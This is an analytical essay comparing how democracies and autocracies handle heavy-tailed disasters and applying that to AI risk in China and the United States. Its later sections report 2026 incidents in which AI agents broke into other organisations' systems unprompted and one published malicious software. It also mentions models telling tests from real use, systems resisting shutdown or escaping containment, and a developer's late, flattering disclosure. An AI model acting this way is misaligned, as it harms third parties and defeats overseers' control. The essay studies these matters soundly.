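*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) estimates the dollar cost of 175 accidents in the nuclear industry, including damage, clean-up and deaths. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 combined. The University of Sussex puts the total for those two at $425 billion, so the others cost about half a billion dollars each on average. Including Chernobyl and Fukushima raises the average to almost $3 billion. Chernobyl happened in an autocracy and Fukushima in a democracy, so comparing average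 costs by regime would be little more than comparing those two accidents.

The costs of accidents since about 1980 fit a Pareto distribution. For accidents above some minimum cost u, here $20 million, the chance that one costs more than x is

P(cost > x) = (u / x)<sup>α</sup>.

A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α were 2, accidents ten times as costly would be 1% as common, so they would add a tenth as much to the total cost. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that α is between 0.5 and 0.6. At 0.55, accidents ten times as costly are still 28% as common, so they add 2.8 times as much to the total. Accidents a hundred times as costly add even more, and so on without limit.

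When α is 1 or less, the average cost is therefore mathematically infinite. Real damage must have some maximum, but nobody knows what it is. In an earlier draft, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) suggest that a worst-case accident near New York or Zurich could cost tens of trillions of dollars. Raising the assumed maximum tenfold raises the average about 2.8 times, so any estimate of the average depends heavily on the guessed cost of an accident that has never happened.

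We can learn even less from a country's own record. Suppose 100 countries each run ten reactors for 40 years, all with the same risk. The industry has about 0.003 accidents per reactor per year that cost over $20 million, so each country can expect 1.2 of them. With α at 0.55, just under 1% of these accidents would cost more than $100 billion. About one country in the 100 would have such a disaster. The other 99 would look much safer, but only because they were luckier.

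Typical accidents can also become less severe while the worst ones become more severe. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the median cost of a nuclear accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier. The 2015 draft suggests that better safety systems may suppress small failures but lead to occasional larger ones. Plants may also have started to report more minor accidents, which would lower the median even if safety had not improved. In Vesco and colleagues' study of floods, most of the effect of political institutions also did not show up in the median.

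The biggest accidents may not follow the pattern of the smaller ones. Wheatley and colleagues compared accidents by the radiation they released and found that Kyshtym, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima were all well above the line that fitted the rest. They call such outliers "dragon kings" and suspect that, past some point, one failure sets off another until nobody can control the accident. The evidence is thin, since the test used only 15 accidents. But if they are right, a good record with small accidents is weak evidence about the risk of large ones. Of the four outliers, two happened in the Soviet Union and two in democracies.

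### Why a few decision-makers might produce more extreme results

Heavy tails make the worst case hard to see under any government. The economist Raaj Sah offers a reason to expect worse extremes under autocracy, even if autocracies do just as well on average. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, builds the argument in four steps:

1. A society divides authority among some number of people, such as politicians, planners and senior officials. An absolute dictatorship has only one.
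2. All of them make mistakes, some more than others, and nobody can reliably tell beforehand who will be bad at the job.
3. Their combined performance determines the wealth and institutions with which the society starts the next period.
4. When many people share authority, one person's mistakes have little effect on the total. When one person holds it all, nothing offsets that person's mistakes.

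Sah compares this to dividing a fortune among investment managers who work independently. To put numbers on it, suppose each manager is equally likely to make 20% or lose 10% on their share. The table gives the result for the whole fortune.

| Number of managers | Average return | Standard deviation | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15 points | 50% |
| 4 | 5% | 7.5 points | 31% |
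| 100 | 5% | 1.5 points | under 0.05% |

The average is the same in every row, but a single manager does far better or far worse than a hundred managers. Sah's examples of the two extremes are Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore and Idi Amin's Uganda.

Over a longer period, centralised and decentralised societies may also differ in their average performance. Sah supposes that a society's performance collapses if its wealth falls below some threshold, as can happen when a country loses its credit rating and cannot borrow for years. A centralised society is more likely to fall below the threshold, and a good leader who arrives later may be unable to undo the damage. For a catastrophe that a society can't recover from, this threshold effect matters more than the spread in performance.

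Sah discusses two old defences of centralised rule. One is that a single authority can coordinate, which was part of the case for collectivising Soviet farms. Sah answers that coordination depends on communication, which is unreliable, and that it causes delays, which do more harm when conditions change quickly. The other is that a society with few rulers will choose them more carefully, as imperial China did with its civil service examinations. Sah accepts that examinations are better than bribery or nepotism, but argues that candidates learn to pass the tests, and that the tests lag behind the abilities a society needs.

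The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the managers act independently. If their returns have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation with 100 managers is almost 11 points instead of 1.5, and adding more managers barely reduces it. Many people share power in a democracy, but they can all be wrong at once. This seems especially likely with a new hazard, when ministers, opposition parties and journalists may rely on the same few experts.

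### Growth varies more under autocracy

Sah offered no statistical test, but Almeida and Ferreira (2002) ran one on economic growth data in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*. They found that growth varied more in autocracies, both between countries and within the same country over time, and that the best and worst performers were both more likely to be autocracies. *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, a post by an economist on the blog Bet On It, quotes their figure that the variance was 4.5 times as large in dictatorships as in democracies.

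A later comparison of growth by decade since 1800 found a smaller gap in variance, at 9.4 in autocracies and 6.0 in democracies. The gap was much larger between 1990 and 2009, at 23.1 against 5.5. In those two decades, growth was negative in 28% of the ten-year spells that began under autocracy and 7% of those that began under democracy. Booms were also more common under autocracy, with growth above 10% a year in 5.5% of spells, compared with 0.6% under democracy. But the difference did not hold between 1900 and 1939, when the First World War and the Great Depression hit several democracies hard.

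None of this proves that individual rulers cause the difference. Autocracies are often poor, at war or dependent on oil, and each of these makes growth more erratic. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, comparing growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. The timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the economy, so a systematic change in growth afterwards suggests that the leader mattered.

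Growth changed more after leaders' deaths than normal fluctuations would explain. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The figure was 2.1 points for autocrats, and the effect was strongest where the ruler faced no political parties or legislature. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in 1986. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect for democratic leaders, but only 22 of the 57 deaths were in democracies, so they could have missed a modest one.

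Other work supports the basic finding. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) used a different test based on randomisation and also found that political leaders matter, particularly outside democracies. *Democracy and Policy Stability* found that democracies change their fiscal and trade policies less over time, and that this explains much of why their output is steadier.

However, it is very hard to tell which leaders made the difference. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contribution of 650 leaders to economic growth and found a statistically significant effect for only about 45. Autocrats were not over-represented among them. The quality of leaders does seem to vary more in autocracies, but so do the other influences on growth, which makes each leader's contribution harder to isolate. Average growth during a leader's time in office was a worse guide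 to that contribution than assuming that every leader was equally good.

### From growth to disasters

Growth data are useful here because they cover every country for nearly every year, giving researchers thousands of observations to measure the spread of outcomes. They are good evidence that outcomes depend more on a leader who has more power. A ruler who can impose a bad economic policy can probably also impose a bad safety policy, and the Great Leap famine was a case of both.

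Estimating the frequency of catastrophes from the spread of ordinary years is much harder. Suppose growth follows a bell curve with the same average under both regimes but 4.5 times the variance in autocracies. A slump three standard deviations below the average for a democracy would then be nearly 60 times as common in an autocracy. That ratio comes almost entirely from assuming a bell curve. Slumps that deep are more common in reality than a bell curve predicts, so the true ratio is probably much smaller, and we can't estimate it from ordinary years.

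Growth figures also don't measure deaths. The people at risk in a famine consume so little that many of them could die with little effect on national income. A fall in oil prices can cause a deep recession that kills few people. Growth can rebound after a war, which raises its variance but doesn't reverse the deaths. Autocracies also tend to exaggerate their growth. Years of inflated Soviet statistics made the collapse in the former Soviet republics in the 1990s look steeper than it was.

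Jones and Olken also checked whether wars became more or less common after a leader died, and found no change. They warned that wars may be too rare for their sample to show an effect, and catastrophes are even rarer than wars.

### How a doubled risk could stay hidden

Suppose that catastrophes strike in 1 of every 1,000 country-years in democracies and 2 of every 1,000 in autocracies, and that historians have perfect records of 4,000 country-years of each. We would expect 4 catastrophes in the democracies and 8 in the autocracies. But if catastrophes are independent of one another, the democracies will have at least as many as the autocracies about 15% of the time by chance, even though their risk is half as high.

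A historian who doesn't know the true risks has to infer them from the record. Suppose the record contains 12 catastrophes. If democracies and autocracies were equally dangerous, each catastrophe would be equally likely to happen in either. If autocracies were twice as dangerous, each would have a two-thirds chance of happening in an autocracy.

| Autocracies' share of the 12 catastrophes | Chance if the risks are equal | Chance if autocracies' risk is double |
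|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 19% | 63% |
| 9 or more | 7% | 39% |
| 10 or more | 2% | 18% |

Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. By that standard, the historian needs at least 10 of the 12 catastrophes to be in autocracies. If the risk in autocracies really is double, this happens only 18% of the time, so the historian will miss the difference about four times out of five. A significant result will also exaggerate the difference, because even a split of 10 to 2 makes autocracies look five times as dangerous.

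If the two regimes were equally dangerous, chance alone would still give autocracies at least twice as many catastrophes as democracies 19% of the time, and the reverse would happen just as often. Even a split of exactly 8 to 4 is only about twice as likely under a doubled risk as under equal risks. Someone who began with no opinion either way should end up about two-thirds confident that autocracies are more dangerous. To detect a doubled risk four times out of five, the historian would need about 60 catastrophes. At these rates, that would take 40,000 country-years, or roughly two centuries of records from every country in the world.

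Real records are less reliable than these imaginary ones. If autocracies hid half of their catastrophes, we would expect the record to show 4 under each type of government, so the doubled risk would not show up. Counting deaths instead of events doesn't help, because one disaster may account for a large share of the total. If catastrophes are equally severe under both types of government, there is a one-in-three chance that the largest of the 12 happens in a democracy, which could make democracies look deadlier overall.

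A real difference between regimes in how often catastrophes happen could therefore not show up in the historical record, and an apparent difference could be due to chance. Both the lack of a clear gap and a list of notorious disasters in autocracies are weak evidence about whether regime type makes a difference.

Near misses are much more common than catastrophes, so they provide more data. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) uses a large database of nuclear accident precursors, faults and events that could have led to an accident. It again finds a Pareto distribution with a separate group of runaway events at the top. It also calculates that designs focused on external causes could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one in 300 years of operating the world's reactors. Comparing regimes this way would require each government to report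 its near misses honestly, and a near miss is easier to hide than an accident because it leaves no victims.

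## The argument that the pattern carries over to AI, premise by premise

The best-known attempt to apply this history to AI is a 2023 Foreign Affairs essay by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They open with Chernobyl and write that "the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China". CNAS has since published two longer reports that repeat the claim.

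### Why Drexel and Kelley expect an AI disaster in China

Drexel and Kelley concentrate on accidents and set aside whether superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. They cite smaller incidents as examples of what could go wrong on a larger scale. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs temporarily cut the value of shares by a trillion dollars within minutes. In 2017, Russia attacked Ukraine with malicious software called NotPetya, which then infected computers around the world. In 2022, drug researchers used AI to design 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in under six hours.

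They give four reasons to expect such accidents to be more likely or more harmful in China:

- The government suppresses news of disasters, so the public can't demand reform. Drexel and Kelley call this "disaster amnesia". After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, officials promised reforms and buried the wreckage. After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in Ohio in 2023, state legislators were working on new safety rules within months.
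- Chinese people are unusually optimistic about the technology. In a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos, nearly four in five thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans.
- The government wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and some of its earlier rushes to catch up ended badly. Besides the Great Leap Forward, Drexel and Kelley cite the commercial satellite launches of the 1990s, when a rocket hit a Chinese town and killed an unknown number of people.
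- Officials who discover a problem often do better by hiding it. In the 1990s, at least a million people contracted HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed the evidence for years, and many of them won promotion.

In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said that optimism alone would not make China dangerous. She was more worried about its causes, including how China treats whistleblowers. They have almost no protection and reach few people, so they risk a great deal for little effect.

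Drexel and Kelley also answer two objections. The first is that China regulates AI more than the United States does. They reply that many of China's rules exist to keep companies obedient to the government and to suppress information that threatens it. The second is that China's systems are less advanced and therefore less dangerous. They reply that companies can steal or copy advanced models and remove the safety features. They concede that the United States also faces a high risk of damaging failures because it pioneers new capabilities.

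CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Drexel and Caleb Withers, made the claim more formally, referring to the "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China". It defines a catastrophe as an event that requires the highest level of state response, causes large losses of life or economic damage, and has effects that are at first unmanageable or mismanaged.

This definition partly builds in the conclusion. If the same AI-assisted cyberattack cuts off electricity in two countries, and one restores it in a day while the other takes three weeks, only the second has had a catastrophe by this definition. Badly governed countries will therefore have more catastrophes even if their accidents are no more frequent.

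### Weak points in the evidence about China

Most of Drexel and Kelley's cases are about what officials did after people had begun to fall ill or die. They are good evidence that Chinese officials hide bad news and respond badly to it, but much weaker evidence that accidents start more often in China.

The number of AI accidents also depends on how many dangerous systems each country builds. Suppose that American companies train three such systems for every Chinese one, and that each Chinese system is twice as likely to fail. Three-fifths of the failures would still be in the United States. Drexel and Kelley could therefore be right about China's safety culture but wrong about where the next accident is most likely. As Chinese companies catch up in the number of systems they build, the difference in safety culture would matter more.

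The survey is hard to interpret too. Drexel and Kelley attribute Chinese optimism to censorship, but they also note that China escaped poverty during decades of rapid technological progress, which could make people optimistic even without censorship. A worried public also doesn't necessarily get safer technology. The historian Niall Ferguson reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that 76% of Americans in a recent poll thought AI needed regulation. But in March 2026, the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate it.

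A different problem with the argument about catching up is that it doesn't depend on autocracy. Drexel and Kelley say that a challenger usually takes more risks than the established leader. That may explain why China would be reckless while it is behind, but if China took the lead, the same reasoning would predict more recklessness in the United States.

### What the inference requires

Drexel and Kelley argue mostly from the failures of autocracies. The more general argument, which starts from the record of democracies, has four steps:

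1. Governments that voters, journalists and courts can hold to account lose fewer people to familiar hazards.
2. Accountability has this effect because people can see the victims, warnings leave time to act, the harm falls on the government's own voters, the hazard recurs, and the government controls the remedy.
3. AI failures have the same features.
4. So if an authoritarian country leads in AI, we should expect more failures or worse ones.

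The claim about familiar hazards holds fairly well for famine and less clearly for disasters and industrial accidents. The explanation fits the cases where democracies failed. Malawi's government lacked the remedy in 2002, southern Sudanese could not vote in 1986, and almost nobody in Japan had seen a reactor melt down before Fukushima.

Whether AI failures are similar depends on the kind of failure. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by writing programs and running them on other computers. In a contained incident, an agent might break into a company's network without permission, and its operators might notice and stop it some days later. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised, in ways they can't readily stop or reverse. If this happened suddenly, people might not notice anything wrong until they could no longer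 control the system.

The table compares these two cases with five older hazards. "Yes" counts for two points and "partly" for one. The scores are judgements, and a reasonable person could score several of them a point higher or lower.

| Hazard | People see the victims in time to demand action | Warnings leave time to act | Harm falls on the government's voters | Recurs within a political career | Government controls the remedy | Total |
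|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Floods | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Earthquakes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | 7 |
| Reactor accidents | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | 5 |
| Pandemics | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | 5 |
| Contained AI-agent incident | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | 6 |
| Sudden loss of control | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | 2 |

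Famine scores highest, and democracies also have their clearest advantage there. The evidence is less clear for floods and even less clear for earthquakes and pandemics. We would expect this pattern if the five features explain the advantage, but five hazards are too few to confirm it, especially when the person giving the scores already knows the record.

Adding up the points also treats every feature as equally important, which is doubtful. A leader needs some warning, but it could come from the current event or from earlier ones. An earthquake gives almost no notice, yet a country that has had several knows it needs strict building codes. Early signs of hunger can help even a government with no experience of famine. A sudden loss of control over AI would offer neither kind of warning, and public pressure afterwards could not make up for that.

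An AI incident whose damage is contained meets the premises about as well as a reactor accident or a pandemic does. Its victims are easy to miss, because they may be companies that don't know an agent has copied their data. But such incidents recur. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements by officials and scientists, notes that China's main standards body for AI has already covered industry reports of systems that resisted shutdown or broke containment.

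### Whether small failures warn of large ones

The best argument for carrying the pattern over to AI is that companies do most of their safety work long before anything goes wrong. A failure may take minutes, but a developer has months to decide how to isolate a system during testing, who may use it, and what results would make the company stop. Journalists, courts and regulators can examine those decisions without reacting at machine speed. But voters hardly notice this work when it succeeds, as with building codes.

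Small failures can make up for this by revealing what the developer got wrong. Suppose a country's AI systems escape their test environments ten times in a year, and each publicised escape leads to a repair that removes 10% of the remaining risk of a severe failure. If all ten become public, the risk falls to 35% of its original level (0.9<sup>10</sup>). If officials hide seven and nobody repairs the faults behind them, it falls only to 73% (0.9<sup>3</sup>). Hiding them would leave the country with about twice the risk, even if its engineers were just as careful.

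This premise makes disaster amnesia matter for AI. One of its two assumptions is that hidden failures go unrepaired. A company might fix a fault in secret, as the Soviet ministry partly did after the Leningrad accident, but engineers elsewhere would not learn from it.

The other assumption is that large failures have the same causes as small ones. This may be less true of AI than of older technologies. Aryamehr Fattahi notes, in a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review backed by more than 30 countries, that models are learning to tell safety tests from real use. If an AI system behaves better when tested, which a dam cannot do, it might pass every test and have no minor incidents before a severe one.

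Making a problem public also doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes it. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tests leading models for dangerous behaviour, reported in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Companies may find it easier to teach a model to refuse a dangerous request than to make sure that it stays within its instructions.

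Democracies' openness can also benefit autocracies. When American companies publish incident reports, Chinese engineers and regulators can read them, and such reports apparently informed the September 2026 version of China's official AI safety framework. A Chinese government that censored every domestic accident could still learn from foreign ones, so the two countries may differ less in knowledge than in openness. But if China led in AI, its own companies would encounter new failures first, and there would be fewer foreign reports to learn from.

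### How much criticism China allows

Drexel and Kelley wrote in 2023, when few people in China were publicly warning about AI, and wondered whether official statements were just for show. Chinese leaders and scientists have since said much more. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". This was his first known reference specifically to losing control of AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech.

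She was not sure what he meant by "control", which in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu, another contributor, saw a subtle but meaningful change and attributed it partly to China's progress. While Chinese models lagged, the government thought it could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. It still imposes only modest requirements on those models.

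Other evidence suggests that concern has grown faster than supervision. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the second version of China's safety framework discussed catastrophic risks in more depth than the first. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. In February 2025, China also set up an AI safety association whose leaders include some of the country's most prominent scientists. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence pivotal, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* considers it more a platform for talking to foreigners than a means of supervising companies.

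Chinese scientists can warn about AI in general. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. These warnings blame no particular official. An engineer who revealed that a favoured company had hidden a serious incident would be much closer to the position of the Wuhan doctors, and that is the sort of criticism that gets problems fixed. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that academics debate AI governance intensely but seem to have limited influence on policy.

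Dong Ting raises a different kind of objection in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), which first appeared in the state newspaper China Daily. Dong argues that countries and companies compete to define AI risk, and that each prefers a definition that suits its own strengths. For instance, American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models presents American companies as both the danger and the necessary partners in controlling it. Dong doesn't discuss Drexel and Kelley, but the argument applies to their claim, since an American think tank has obvious reasons to locate the danger in China. It applies equally to China's insistence that safety should not be the monopoly of a few countries. Such motives are a reason to check the evidence carefully, but they don't make a claim false. Dong also accepts that technical safeguards are needed however people define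 the risk.

### Harm that crosses borders

Sen's argument requires the people at risk to have a vote. Many of the people an AI failure could harm would live in other countries, and voters might not punish their own government for harm done abroad.

Suppose a safeguard would cost American companies and taxpayers $20 billion and prevent an expected $50 billion of harm worldwide, a quarter of it in the United States. The world as a whole would benefit, but Americans would pay $20 billion to avoid $12.5 billion of harm, so a government that perfectly represented its voters would reject the safeguard. That government would be accountable to its own voters but not to everyone at risk, much like Britain's Parliament when famine struck India.

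An autocracy has no advantage in principle, since it answers to even fewer people. But if a catastrophe killed the same proportion of people everywhere, about 17% of the dead would be Chinese and 4% American, because China has more people. Chinese leaders also might not be able to protect their supporters. An official's family can afford to move away from a flood plain, but money may not protect them from a new pathogen or a failure of the global financial system. The leaders' winning coalition would be as exposed as everyone else, which gives the leaders a reason to prevent such a disaster.

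Countries that build no advanced AI have the least say. In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Drexel notes that the hazards fall unequally on the countries pushing the technology forward and on those less able to cope with a serious failure. Yet many developing countries distrust the American emphasis on existential risk because they fear that strict safety rules would keep them from benefiting from AI.

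Open models make it even harder to say whose regime type matters. Chinese companies have published many of their models for anyone to download, and Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to this in his July speech. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model, a Brazilian company removes its safeguards, and the modified model damages a hospital in Kenya. The developer works under an autocracy, the company that altered the model works under a democracy, and the victims live under a third government. Drexel and Kelley fear the reverse case, in which Chinese companies alter American models. A statistical comparison that assigned each accident to one country would be misleading in either case.

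Harm abroad can still lead to earlier disclosure, as Chernobyl's fallout did. If a Chinese developer's AI agent broke into a foreign company's computers, it might leave traces there, and that company would have no reason to keep a Chinese official's secret. An agent that escaped only within its developer's own data centre would leave nothing for outsiders to find. We should therefore expect democracies and autocracies to differ most in openness about accidents that stay within the developer's network or country.

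Neither the American nor the Chinese government answers to the other country's citizens, so each can protect those citizens only through agreements or self-restraint. The two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to begin talks on AI. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, urges both countries to work together. Drexel expects little from such talks and thinks spreading American AI faster than China spreads its own may be more effective.

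### Companies, competition and the power to stop

Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) describes American AI as driven mainly by private investment and China's as driven by state planning. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company the way they can remove a president, so they have to persuade politicians to write rules, and regulators then need people who can tell whether a model is dangerous. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries, the people who know most about testing models often lack the authority to act on the results. As of mid-2026, the American government's review of new models was voluntary.

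AI companies also influence the politicians who might regulate them. Ferguson reports that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by an OpenAI co-founder and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in a year to oppose regulation. The federal centre that tests AI models had a budget of about $10 million. Most voters may want safer AI, but few choose a candidate mainly on that issue, while the companies care about it a great deal. This weakens the comparison with famine, where voters know whom to blame and no wealthy industry campaigns against famine relief.

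Rivalry with China gives politicians another reason to put speed first. When President Trump postponed an order on voluntary reviews in May 2026, he said the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that. He signed a weaker version in June. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how AI companies promoted the idea of a race, for example through a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey in which a majority of national security professionals put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risk, supported the survey, but the respondents included former senior officials and retired military officers.

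*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites Drexel and Kelley's 2023 essay among the arms-race arguments that people use to justify abandoning established safety standards. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls this "safety revisionism" and warns that it could leave the American military with less reliable technology than its rivals have. The criticism is a little unfair to the essay, which urged American companies and the government to strengthen their safety work. It fits *Promethean Rivalry* better, because there Drexel recommends that the United States extend its lead as far as possible and talk less about risk abroad.

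That advice conflicts with his earlier argument. If countries that are behind take more risks, widening the gap could make China more reckless. It might still be worthwhile if it kept the most dangerous systems out of China for long enough, but Drexel would have to show that this benefit outweighed the added risk. Ferguson instead argues for a détente based on AI arms control, because he thinks less competition between the superpowers would also reduce the pressure on companies.

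A central authority might also be able to stop dangerous work faster, as the Wuhan lockdown suggests. A Chinese leader who decided to halt AI training would face no opposition party or independent court. Chinese agencies have already shown they can respond to an early warning. After the AI agent OpenClaw became popular, several issued warnings and inspected the cloud platforms that hosted it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

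But a leader has to hear about a danger before stopping it. Suppose that in an autocracy, bad news takes 20 days to get from a company to the leader, who then takes one day to impose a halt, while a democracy takes two days to learn of the problem and 30 to agree on what to do. The autocracy stops the work 11 days sooner. If fear of punishment means the news takes 60 days instead of 20, the autocracy stops the work 29 days later than the democracy. Central power is therefore less of an advantage when only a few engineers know about the danger than when it is obvious to everyone. If a failure took only hours, neither government would act in time, and the outcome would depend on what the operators had prepared.

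The leader also has to make the right decision. A single ruler can halt a whole industry or order it to speed up, so by Sah's reasoning we should expect more extreme results, both good and bad.

### How much of the inference holds up

The strongest conclusion is that a Chinese company or local official would probably take longer than an American one to reveal an AI accident, at least if no outsider could detect it. The Soviet cover-ups, the manipulated accident totals and the undercounted COVID-19 deaths all support this, although they involve other hazards. American companies also have commercial reasons to hide accidents, but they are more exposed to journalists, lawsuits and former employees.

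The evidence moderately supports the idea that an authoritarian government would be slower to correct a mistaken AI policy, as China was with zero-COVID. This matters most if AI causes harm over months or years, since an open society could then notice and change course. There is little support for the claim that more accidents begin under autocracies. The historical studies can't establish it even for chemical plants, and for AI the answer depends mostly on how many dangerous systems each country builds and how carefully its companies work.

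We can learn almost nothing from the historical pattern about what would happen once a sudden loss of control had begun. Regime type could matter only beforehand, through the repairs made after smaller failures and the rules a government was willing to enforce. Yi Zeng has said that there is no practical way yet to keep superintelligence from posing a catastrophic risk. If he is right, voters can demand that a government stop or slow the work, but they can't demand a proven safeguard the way they can demand a levee.

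The weight to give regime type therefore depends on what share of the danger comes with warnings. Suppose an autocracy is twice as likely as a democracy to let a severe failure happen after months of warnings, and equally likely to suffer one without warning. If 80% of a democracy's risk comes from failures with warnings, the autocracy's total risk is 1.8 times as high. If the share is 20%, it is 1.2 times as high. These figures also assume that the democracy acts on its warnings. An average drawn from past democracies may be a poor guide to whether the United States will do so while it is racing China.

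## AI incidents so far and how they came to light

In 2026, AI agents run by American companies broke into other organisations' computers several times without being told to, mostly while the companies were training or testing them. No one is known to have been physically harmed, so these were contained incidents, which give people time to react. They are the best evidence so far of how quickly an AI failure becomes known in a democracy and what people then do about it.

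### How long the public waited

The table lists the cases with the clearest dates. The last column gives the number of days from the start of each break-in until the public knew about it.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Who revealed it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (whose agents) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5, then 10 |
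| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | About 23 September | Australian government | About 96 |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic | 91 to 120 for the earliest |
| Agents said to be Google's Gemini, probing Epoch AI's website | 20 October | Unclear | By 16 November | Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs | At most 27 |

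Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, detected the attack itself, reported it to the police, and described it publicly on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used or who was running them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data were safe. OpenAI's staff traced the attack to their own agents on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) admitted it a day later.

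According to that admission, OpenAI's security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This was true, but the alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack peaked and three days after the victim made it public.

The Medicare case took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and took some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

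The delay of about 96 days had three parts:

- OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn of the break-in. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs.
- It took another 29 days to tell the Australian government, by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws.
- The government took about 13 more days to tell the public. Staff first noticed the email after almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived.

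HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, about a week before the government formally learned of the breach.

The public knew within two days about all four of the nuclear and chemical accidents in democracies compared earlier. People nearby can hardly miss an explosion or a cloud of gas, but nobody at the Australian agency seems to have noticed the agent. If OpenAI had not searched its records, or had not disclosed what it found, the break-in might still be secret.

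Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also revealed its own incidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the company had found break-ins at three organisations during badly configured tests, going back to April. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that in one case an agent published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real computers during the hour or so it was available. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on 10 September that Anthropic had since found a fourth case. Meta has also said that its models broke into real systems during testing.

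These disclosures came in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that one victim's announcement led other companies to search their records or to publish what they had already found.

The evidence for the Gemini case is weaker. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary, reports that the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. About 40 of them then probed the website of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, looking for confidential information. Epoch AI noticed, but could not confirm that the agents were using Google's model. Hugging Face also detected agents that it could not identify.

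The Hugging Face attack weakens one reason for expecting cross-border accidents to come to light quickly. Swedish engineers could trace Chernobyl's fallout from the wind direction, but Hugging Face could not identify whose agents had attacked it, even with a log of more than 17,000 events. If a Chinese developer's agents broke into a foreign company, the victim might announce the break-in within days but never learn who was responsible unless the developer admitted it.

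### Warnings inside OpenAI

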